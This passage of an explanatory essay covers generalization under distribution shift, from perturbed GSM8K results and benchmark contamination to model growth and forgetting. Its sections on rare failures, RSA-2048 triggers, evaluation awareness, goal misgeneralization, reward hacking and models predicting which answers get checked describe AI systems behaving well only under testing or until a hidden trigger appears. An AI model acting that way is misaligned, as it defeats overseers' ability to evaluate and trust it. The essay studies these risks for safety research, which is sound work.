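In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 variants, keeping the numbers but changing other parts of the problems, and tested four models. The first row of the table gives accuracy on the original problems. The other rows give accuracy on the altered problems, with more weight on the more heavily altered ones.

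| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Padding with inessential detail | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Changes in wording, spelling or length hardly affected the two stronger models. But irrelevant sentences considerably reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, as earlier studies had found for older models. These results suggest that models become less sensitive to the surface of a problem as they improve, at least for simple arithmetic.

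All four models did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the impossibility. The three larger models pointed it out in only 7% to 8% of cases, and Phi-4-mini in 47%. Otherwise, they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. They may have learned the shortcut of always calculating an answer, which would rarely be wrong in training because nearly every textbook math problem has one. But Golsefid also instructed the models to return a number in a fixed format, which may have made them less likely to point out the impossibility.

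None of the models in these two studies was among the strongest available in 2026. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and Barker and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size. We can't infer from their failures how the leading models would do, though the stronger models' resistance to rewording is a reason to expect smaller drops.

### What new problems can show

The strongest models of 2026 have also scored highly on problems that people wrote to be new. These scores are evidence against the view that language models only reproduce their training data, because the answers had not been published. They don't show that the models can handle out-of-distribution problems in general, because a new problem may combine familiar methods, and developers can train a model on thousands of similar problems before the test.

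Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, provide evidence that such practice can matter. They searched the data used in the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open language model, for reworded benchmark questions. Standard checks for leaked questions miss rewordings because they compare strings of text. When the researchers fine-tuned models on reworded questions, scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form. Scores on related benchmarks did not rise, and training on text about similar topics that did not restate a question produced no such gain.

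A model can therefore do well on unseen questions from a benchmark without improving as much at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. How far this applies to the leading models is unknown, because their developers don't publish the training data. The most direct test would be to repeat the CLIP experiment with a language model, by removing one kind of problem from its training data and retraining it. Testing each kind of problem would require a full training run and a reliable way to find every example of it among trillions of words.

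## Why a guarantee about averages does not rule out rare disasters

Even if a hospital's test cases match its future patients, a test with no failures limits only how often the software fails on average. Suppose the software recommends drug doses, some of its possible errors would kill a patient, and it makes no fatal error in 10,000 test cases. Software with a fatal error rate of $p$ passes such a test with probability $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3 in 10,000. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. But over ten million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 3,000 fatal errors. To lower the limit to one expected fatal error in ten million uses, the hospital would need about 30 million test cases without a fatal error, three times the number of uses.

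Giving fatal errors a larger loss doesn't solve the problem. The bound for a single function assumed losses between 0 and 1, and it widens in proportion to the range of the losses. If a fatal error counts as much as a million ordinary ones, the gap for 10,000 examples grows from 1.4 percentage points to the equivalent of about 13,600 ordinary errors per patient.

How much this matters depends on the application. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where developers have to avoid the worst case. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits this distinction to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

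### Failures too rare to appear in tests

In 2020, a reader of one of Christiano's proposals described a model that would probably pass its tests and still cause a disaster. Suppose developers test a model on $N$ questions and then use it on $10N$ more from the same pool. The model can't tell the two groups apart, but it gives a catastrophic answer to any question with probability $1/(10N)$. Its chance of passing all the tests is

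$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$$

and its chance of at least one catastrophic answer in use is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10N}\right)^{10N} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

Christiano agreed that matching distributions guarantee only average quality, and that failures too rare to show up in training need a separate remedy. The example gives no reason to think a model with such rare failures is likely, but a test with no failures can't rule one out. The arithmetic is the same if the failures aren't random and the model always fails on one kind of question that makes up $1/(10N)$ of the pool.

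One remedy is adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Ziegler and his colleagues tried this on a classifier meant to reject text completions in which someone gets injured, and built a tool to help people find its mistakes. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the limits of this approach. Users may come across inputs that the testers never considered, and attackers may search harder than the testers did. A capable system might also avoid failing whenever it detects signs of training. Random search is also slow, since finding a one-in-a-billion failure takes a billion trials on average.

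Some inputs that trigger bad behavior are impossible to find in practice. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but no tester can produce them. If someone eventually publishes them, they could appear in the model's input during ordinary use.

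Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares several methods on the simple case of a model choosing a single token. One is importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the output more common, then reweights the results, much like the correction for young and old patients. If a failure occurs on one in a billion ordinary inputs but on one in 100 of the selected ones, a few thousand samples may give a rough estimate. Another method extrapolates from the network's internal activations. Neither helps with RSA-2048, because any distribution of inputs that researchers can construct gives the correct factors practically no probability.

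### Learning the prior

The proposal under discussion in 2020, which Christiano called "learning the prior", addressed a different problem, how to answer questions unlike the training data. It relies on human judgment to get from old questions to new ones, and uses machine learning only where training and test questions match.

Take the photos in which every husky stands in snow and every other dog on grass. The old photos $D$ have labels, and the new photos $D^*$, some of which show huskies on lawns, don't. Instead of training a network on $D$ and hoping for the best, we look for a written note $Z$ that would help people label the photos. One candidate is "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". Another is "if the bottom half of the photo is white, it shows a husky". The method chooses the note that maximizes

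$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

Here $\text{Prior}(Z)$ is how plausible people find the note before they see the data, and $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability they would give to label $y$ for photo $x$ if they took the note as true. Both notes fit the old photos perfectly, so the one with the higher prior is chosen.

People then use the winning note to label a random sample of the new photos. A second model learns to imitate these labels, then labels the rest. Its training and test photos come from the same collection, so the usual guarantee applies to how well it imitates people who have the note.

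Human plausibility easily decides between two notes that fit equally well, but it may not when the shortcut fits better. Suppose the snow note is wrong on 2% of 1,000 old photos and the wolf note on 5%, and people using each note assign probabilities that reflect those error rates. The sum of the log probabilities is then about 100 higher for the snow note, so people would have to find the wolf note more than $10^{43}$ times as plausible for it to be chosen. A longer note could score higher than both by describing a husky and adding that most huskies in the old collection happen to stand in snow. People labeling the new photos would know to ignore the added detail about the old collection.

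For harder problems, the note might have to contain everything an ordinary network would learn from billions of examples, because otherwise the method would give worse answers than ordinary training. No one could read such a note, so Christiano suggested that AI systems help people consult it. A reader objected that these systems would also have to handle unfamiliar questions. Christiano replied that developers should train them on old and new questions together, or train a separate system for each. He later became less optimistic about compressing the knowledge into a manageable form, and expected that the note $Z$ would have to resemble the structure of a neural network. In another version of the proposal, the parts of a network have labels, such as "detects dog ears", and people judge whether the labeled parts fit together sensibly.

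### Checking answers at random

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the proposal was useful but disagreed about the reason. He doubted that training and deployment questions ever fully match, because the training questions come first and a model might detect the difference. For example, a model could get some information about the date from whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048.

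Hubinger valued the ability to check any answer the model gives, which he called verifiability. People with the note can do this because they can produce a reference answer to any new question. If they pick answers to check at random, those answers are a representative sample of all the model's answers. Suppose a model answers a million questions and people find no failures in 10,000 random checks. The limit on the failure rate is again about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in the million, even if the training data came from an entirely different source.

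A critic replied that this was just the i.i.d. assumption applied to a validation set, and that it fails in the same way if the model can predict which answers people will check. Hubinger accepted the second point but thought that true randomness would not be hard to obtain. The two largely came to agree on the first point. A match between the training data and the checked questions helps the model do well on the checks. Safety depends mainly on the match between the checked questions and the rest, which makes the result of the checks trustworthy.

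Hubinger wanted to go further and let people accept an answer if the model's justification convinced them that they would have reached it themselves. The critic pointed out that this assumes people are convinced only by true claims. Hubinger shared the worry, but noted that other proposals for supervising AI systems, such as debate between two systems before a human judge, rely on much the same assumption. Either way, random checks guarantee only average behavior, so they don't rule out the model that fails once in $10N$ questions.

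### The agent that ran past the coin

Christiano also distinguished failures in which a system is confused from failures in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. The second kind worried him more, because a competent system can do more damage. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) called this second kind goal misgeneralization and gave the first demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward.

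Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, the program that plays, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave no way to tell them apart. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of huskies and snow, but here it led to a series of competent actions instead of a wrong label.

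Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing whether an agent's behavior is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule without one. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world where they could compute the probabilities, an agent that reliably went to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for an agent that got stuck.

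Another test shows how hard it is to identify the goal an agent has learned. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

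Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. But varying the levels this way works only if developers know which coincidence to remove. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which can give more weight to the rare levels where the two goals require different behavior.

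The scores also have to be compared with a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and an agent with standard training did only 3.63 percentage points better. That advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

### Similar failures in language models

The CoinRun agents were small networks trained on one game, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about current language models. Later work has found comparable effects in them, mostly in artificial settings. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training questions was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent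 Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which success in training destroyed performance elsewhere. They took easy multiple-choice science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They first fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to imitate two characters in equal measure. Alice answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions marked A.

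The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions marked A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on the same questions marked B dropped from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The reward made one existing behavior more common, and that behavior included refusing every question marked B.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as deliberately artificial. Neither character answered both kinds of question, so the model had no example of the behavior the developers would have wanted. The experiment shows that rewarding good answers on one distribution can make answers on another much worse, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

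### Models that can recognize a test

The labels A and B stand for the difference between a test and real use, which many models can detect without labels. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test results no longer describe its behavior in real use, even if the test tasks and real tasks look alike to the developers.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers in 1% of real uses, but never when it classifies its input as a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the testers will see a rate of 0.1%. If it recognizes all of them, it will pass 10,000 tests no matter how often it fails in real use.

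Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation was 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. But the real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic, and the style of the model that wrote a conversation also affected the ratings.

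These figures measure what the models can detect when told to look for tests, which may be more than they detect unprompted. Developers therefore also count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

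The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. A low rate is hard to interpret because, as the report adds, a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it failed to recognize one.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight models, the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on their answers. So if a model often recognizes tests, that is a reason to distrust a good test result, but it doesn't show that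 the model behaves worse in use.

More realistic tests can remove some of the clues, but perhaps not all. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real life. A model could reasonably infer from the task alone that it is being tested. Random checks of real answers avoid this problem because the inputs are real, but they find a disaster only after it has happened.

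### How quickly the situation changes

The distinction between training and deployment combines several differences. During training, the weights change, mistakes do little harm, the system has no contact with the outside world, and the distribution is known. Deployment is supposed to reverse all four, but in practice these changes can happen at different times. Developers may keep updating a model that people already use, or give it internet access while it is still training. An agent also changes its own distribution as it improves, because it reaches situations it couldn't reach before. The largest shift may therefore happen during training, when a system becomes capable of plans it couldn't have formed earlier.

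Some safety researchers respond that developers should keep a separate testing phase, with fixed weights, no outside access and test cases chosen to differ from the training data. Others doubt that anyone can completely isolate a very capable system. They would rather compare how fast the distribution shifts with how fast developers update and supervise the model. If a gradual shift adds 0.1 percentage points to a model's error rate each day, retraining every 30 days keeps the increase to about 3 points, provided each retraining fully corrects for the shift. With yearly retraining, the increase reaches about 36 points.

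Frequent updates help only if each one carries over to the period that follows. Barzdukas and colleagues tested this with questions marked with years from 2024 to 2027. They trained a model to imitate characters who answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to 2025 questions, and later to 2026 questions. Each round improved performance on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. None of the characters answered 2027 questions, so the setup made this result likely. But a developer checking only the latest year's scores would have seen an improvement after every update.

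The speed of supervision matters for rare failures too. If the dosing software runs a million times a day with a fatal error rate of 3 in 10,000, it makes about 300 fatal errors a day. A daily review could stop it after about 300 deaths, and a monthly review after about 9,000. When a single failure is unacceptable, someone has to check each dose before the patient receives it, because even an immediate review afterward would be too late.

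## Adding parameters to a trained model

A hospital that retrains its X-ray software every month still has a network of the same size, which can represent the same set of functions. To enlarge that set, engineers have to add parameters. They could train a bigger network from scratch, but it would have to relearn everything the old one had learned. In model growth, they instead put the trained weights into a larger network and continue training. This usually increases both the range of functions the network can represent and the computation it needs for each answer.

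### Widening a layer

A network's layers consist of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, most often ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which the next layer multiplies by an outgoing weight and adds to the contributions of the other units.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8, so it contributes 2.4. To widen the layer, we add a second unit with the same incoming weights, and therefore the same activation, and set both outgoing weights to 0.4. Together the two units contribute 3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4, or 2.4 again. On an input that gives an activation of 5, the contribution is 4 in both networks. This method comes from *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), which called such changes function-preserving because the larger network at first gives the same outputs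 as the old one.

The larger network can represent functions that the old one couldn't, but only if the two copies become different. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the loss, and identical copies have identical effects. If a training step moves one outgoing weight from 0.4 to 0.39, it moves the other to 0.39 too, and the incoming weights also stay equal. The pair would act as a single unit however long training lasted. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, so the larger network matches the old one only approximately. The noise is unnecessary if the training method switches units off at random, since the copies then receive different updates.

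They tested this on an ImageNet classifier. They trained a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, but in less training time.

### Adding a layer

To make a network deeper, Chen and colleagues insert a layer that initially passes its input on unchanged. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU a second time changes nothing. It fails with some other functions, such as the logistic sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1 and would squeeze the result again.

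Transformers, the networks behind current language models, make this easier. Each of their blocks calculates a change and adds it to its input. A new block can therefore take the form

$$x \mapsto x + \alpha B(x)$$

where $B(x)$ is the change and $\alpha$ is a single adjustable number called a gate. With $\alpha = 0$, the block has no effect. If $x$ is 5 and $B(x)$ is 2, the output is 5, and if training raises $\alpha$ to 0.1, the output becomes 5.2. The first training step can change only the gate, because the weights inside $B$ make no difference while the gate is closed. Once it opens slightly, they start to learn too.

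The other option is to omit the gate and set the block's output weights, the last ones applied inside $B$, to zero. The block again contributes nothing at first, and the first training step changes only those output weights. Engineers shouldn't combine the two options, because if the gate and the output weights are all zero, changing either alone has no effect on the output, so training never changes them.

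### Three ways to grow a language model

Block expansion applies the second option to a finished language model. LLaMA Pro, released in 2024, was built from a model with 32 blocks. Its developers inserted eight copies of existing blocks, set the copies' output weights to zero, and then trained only the new blocks, using code and mathematics.

Stacking duplicates trained layers without zeroing anything, so it changes the function the model computes. If a model with layers 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, the second copy of layer 1 receives the output of layer 3, which is very different from the input it was trained on. The loss jumps, and further training has to bring it down again.

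The copies can also go next to their originals, as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) found almost no difference between the two orders. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that placing the copies side by side worked better for well-trained models. In such models, the weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer right after the last. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this made the average weight size drop by about ten times the usual difference between neighboring layers. The advantage of side-by-side placement appeared only after the original model had trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. This may explain why Bu, who grew models partway through training, didn't see it.

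Upcycling turns an ordinary (dense) model into a mixture of experts. Engineers copy part of each block several times and add a router, which sends each token to one or a few of the copies. As in widening, the copies have to become different. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work on upcycling needed noise of more than 50%, because a new router starts out random and can't yet send different kinds of token to different copies. They instead doubled the number of experts in an existing mixture, where the router was already trained. Noise of 1% of the weights' spread was enough there, and it raised accuracy by about one percentage point compared with exact copies.

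*Reversible Foundations* (2026) cites Qwen1.5-MoE, which was built from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters and matched a dense model with 7 billion at roughly a quarter of the training cost. But mixtures of experts cost less to train than dense models of similar quality even when trained from scratch, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the saving came from reusing the old weights.

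### How much computation growth saves

Whether growing a model works better than training one from scratch depends on whether the computation used to train the small model counts. In the largest of these experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 17 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers, trained it on 300 billion more tokens, doubled its experts and trained it on a final 100 billion. The resulting model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 64.2% on a set of benchmarks, 6.2 points higher than a model trained from scratch with as much computation as the growth stages used.

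This comparison leaves out the training that went into the original model, which scored 58.6% before it grew. The model trained from scratch ended at about 58.0%, below where the grown model started. In a smaller test, from 3 to 6 billion parameters, the grown model had the same head start. Every model in the table had the same further training after growth.

| Training steps before growth | Accuracy right after growth | Accuracy after further training | Gain |
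|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained from scratch) | 30.6% | 38.8% | 8.2 |
| 24,000 | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| 48,000 | 42.3% | 47.2% | 4.9 |
| 88,000 | 46.4% | 49.0% | 2.6 |

When Wang and colleagues instead gave every model the same total computation, including the computation used to train the small model, growing a model worked about as well as training from scratch or slightly better. It worked worse if they grew the model so late that little computation remained. So growth is worthwhile for a developer who already has a small model, but makes little difference for one who has to train it first.

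The table also shows that a longer-trained model gains less after growth. Part of this is expected, since higher scores are harder to improve. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the effect in more than 450 training runs with small language models. If the original model trains on $D_1$ tokens and the second stage uses $D_2$, the loss follows

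$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + E$$

where $E$ is the part that no amount of training removes and the other constants are positive. A larger $D_1$ lowers the starting point but also shrinks the exponent that determines how much further training helps. Suppose the exponent drops from 0.10 to 0.05. Doubling the second-stage tokens then removes about 3% of the reducible loss instead of 7%. The same formula fitted widening, stacking and further training on new data without any growth.

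Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested when growing a trained model saves compute. They widened language models to as many as 1.2 billion parameters and compared them with models of the same size trained from scratch, without counting the compute used to train the original models. Doubling the size saved compute most reliably. The savings shrank as the growth factor rose, and beyond some factor training from scratch was just as good. The savings also shrank with longer training and were most likely at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. Developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens, and one trillion tokens is already 1,000 per parameter for a model with a billion parameters. If the trend continues that far, doubling such a model would save little or nothing.

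Preserving the function turned out to be unnecessary. Mallik and colleagues multiplied all the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added noise to both. This spoiled the outputs, but the model recovered within a few steps and ended up better than models widened by Net2Net. Bu likewise found that new layers with random or copied weights learned faster than layers that started at zero. Preserving the function is still useful when people need to use the larger model right away.

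Growing a model saves the most compute when the growth is planned from the start. Bu trained a single-layer model with 0.27 billion parameters for 80% of the steps, then expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters for the remaining 20%. The compute for each step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the average step used as much as a step of a 1.6-billion-parameter model (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 7), compared with 7 billion for training the full model throughout. The final loss was within 0.2% of the full model's. Training the large network alone for the last 20% of the steps gave a clearly worse result, so what the single layer had learned was useful. But this model was meant to grow, and the result doesn't show that a finished model would benefit as much from being expanded.

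### Low-rank adapters

Many developers add parameters to a language model for a different reason, which is to avoid adjusting billions of weights during fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, they freeze each weight matrix $W$ and train a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. Either $A$ or $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's outputs at first.

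Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a matrix of the same size as $W$. For example, if $B$ is a column containing 1 and 2 and $A$ is a row containing 3 and 4, then

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and we can add these four numbers to the four weights of a 2 × 2 matrix. After training, developers can merge the adapter in this way and delete $A$ and $B$, which leaves exactly as many parameters as before. The original network could therefore have represented the adapted function all along, with different weights. LoRA makes fine-tuning cheaper but doesn't enlarge the hypothesis class. A new transformer block generally can't be merged like this, because it applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU between its weights.

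### Catastrophic forgetting

A grown model needs further training, which can erase what it learned before. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. It can occur even in a model with two weights that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose that in the old data the answer is 2 when both inputs are 1, and the model learned $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. In the new data, the answer is 3 when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. Training on the new data raises $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ is 0. For the old input, the model now predicts 4 instead of 2.

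The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ fit both tasks, and training on the old and new data together would have found them, so the model had enough capacity for both. It forgot the old task because nothing in the new data penalized errors on the old input.

Adding parameters can protect a model's old skills, because engineers can freeze the old weights and train only the new ones. Progressive neural networks, a design from 2016, add new units to every layer for each new task and freeze all the earlier ones. Training never overwrites the old weights, but the network grows with every task, and someone has to specify the current task. A recent experiment with a language model shows that freezing the old weights is not enough to protect old skills if all tasks share the same new blocks.

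### What 604 million new parameters added

The number of parameters added to a trained model can overstate the capacity it gains. Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues (2025), in *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion*, trained small image classifiers and then doubled their units, giving the new ones random weights. After five more passes through a set of handwritten digits, 82% to 93% of the new units output zero for every image. On photos of clothing, the share was 43% to 52%. A ReLU unit in this state no longer learns, because small changes to its weights don't affect its output. Letting new units borrow weights from old ones prevented the problem in these tests. The networks had only one hidden layer, so the rates may be quite different in language models.

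*What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (Lok, 2026) proposes a different count, called functional rank. For each parameter, we make a slight change and record how much every output changes. Each list of changes is one direction in which the model can move. The functional rank is the number of these directions that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For example, the function $(a+b)x$ has two parameters but a rank of 1, because changing $a$ has the same effect as changing $b$, while $ax + bx^2$ has a rank of 2.

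Lok took a transformer with 253 million parameters and 12 blocks, trained on Wikipedia articles, and added 36 blocks with their gates closed, for a total of 857 million parameters. While the gates are closed, the weights inside the new blocks have no effect, so the 604 million new parameters can add at most 36 directions, one for each gate. Lok measured 36 added directions. When Lok disabled 9, 18 or 27 of the new blocks, the number dropped to 27, 18 or 9, respectively.

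He then froze the old weights and trained the new blocks on novels and afterward on computer code. He measured how much the model retained by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it chooses among when predicting the next token.

| Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Training in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 | Novels |
| Novels | 28 | 437–481 | Code |

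All 36 directions remained independent in each of three runs, although the model lost nearly all its skill at predicting the novels. The directions changed, and most of those the model used for code were close to perpendicular to those it had used for novels. The same happened when Lok started the new blocks with zero output weights instead of closed gates. The rank of these blocks started at zero, rose to 36 during training and stayed there.

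A model can forget without losing functional rank, because rank describes how many ways the model can change, while forgetting depends on its current parameter values. Lok illustrates this with the function $\theta x$. Changing $\theta$ slightly has the same effect whether $\theta$ is 2 or 200, so the rank is the same, but if the right value is 2, the model with $\theta = 200$ is useless. The two rows of the table also differ in whether the forgetting can be undone. The old weights never changed, so closing all the gates would restore the original model and its perplexity of 25.9 on Wikipedia. What the model learned about novels existed only in the new blocks, and training on code overwrote it.

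The result is less surprising than it may sound. Each direction is a list of 12.9 million numbers, since Lok recorded a score for each of 50,257 tokens at 256 positions, and 36 lists that long will almost always be independent unless something forces them to overlap. In a harder test, Lok found that the new directions were also independent of those the old weights provide, but he could compare them with only 64 to 1,024 randomly sampled old directions. The old model has 253 million parameters, so it may already be able to produce any small change in the 12.9 million outputs, in which case none of the new directions would be independent of all the old ones.

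The study, by a single author, uses one small starting model and doesn't test whether the added directions are useful. Lok says researchers would have to show that functional rank predicts performance before using it to guide growth. The experiment is still a clear case of forgetting without any loss of this kind of capacity, much as in the model with two weights.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet photos apart. They measured how well it learned each new task, regardless of what it remembered of earlier ones. In an early version of the work, accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about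 what a model without hidden layers achieves.

Networks that have lost plasticity tend to have many inactive units, very large weights and activations that vary in only a few independent ways. Growing the network adds units that start without these problems, which should help. But the new units can become inactive too, as they did in the small image classifiers, and Liew and Kato link loss of plasticity to their finding that heavily trained models learn more slowly after growing. Mallik and colleagues multiply the old weights by 0.4 partly to counter loss of plasticity, since this reverses some of the weights' increase in size.

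Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity without enlarging the network. Their method repeatedly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the units that contribute least, so the network always has some fresh units. Most of the evidence for plasticity loss comes from networks much smaller than current language models, trained on long series of artificial tasks, so it's unclear how severe the problem is for a model that developers update a few times a year.

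### Replaying old data in a model of fixed size

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new. In the example with two weights, replay leads training to 3 and −1. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues tested replay on language models in 2024. They took models trained on one large collection of text and, without adding parameters, continued training them on another, raising the learning rate again at the start and then lowering it gradually. With 5% old text, a model with 10 billion parameters did about as well as one trained from scratch on both collections. For a smaller model that moved from English to German, 25% was enough.

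Lok cites this work as a reason to doubt that continual learning requires growth at all. A model of fixed size also takes no more compute to run after each update, whereas Lok's grown model computes four times as many blocks for every token. But replay can fail. Another of Lok's runs trained all the weights on new text with some old text mixed in, and perplexity on Wikipedia still rose from 25.9 to about 127. Lok used this run as a deliberate example of destroying an old skill, so it is weak evidence about replay with well-chosen settings. Replay also doesn't remove the slowdown that Liew and Kato found, since their formula still fitted when a quarter of the second-stage data was old.

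Replay requires the old data. A hospital may have had to delete it, and people who fine-tune an open model usually never had it. Without that data, freezing the old weights and gating the new blocks at least lets them return to the original model. Growth also helps when the fixed model is too small. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model grown from 17 to 70 billion parameters scored 3 points higher than the 17-billion-parameter model at equal total computation.

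## Updating the weights at test time

Developers can also keep a network's size fixed and update its weights while people use it. Researchers call this test-time training and use it for two problems. If the test data have shifted, the updates adapt the model to the new distribution. The updates can also specialize a model for the question at hand when the data haven't shifted but the model is too small to do everything well. Success on one of these problems is only weak evidence that the method will work on the other.

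### Learning from an image without a label

A new patient's scan arrives without a diagnosis, so ordinary training can't use it. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a second task that is self-supervised, meaning it needs no human labels. A program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The angle the program used serves as the label.

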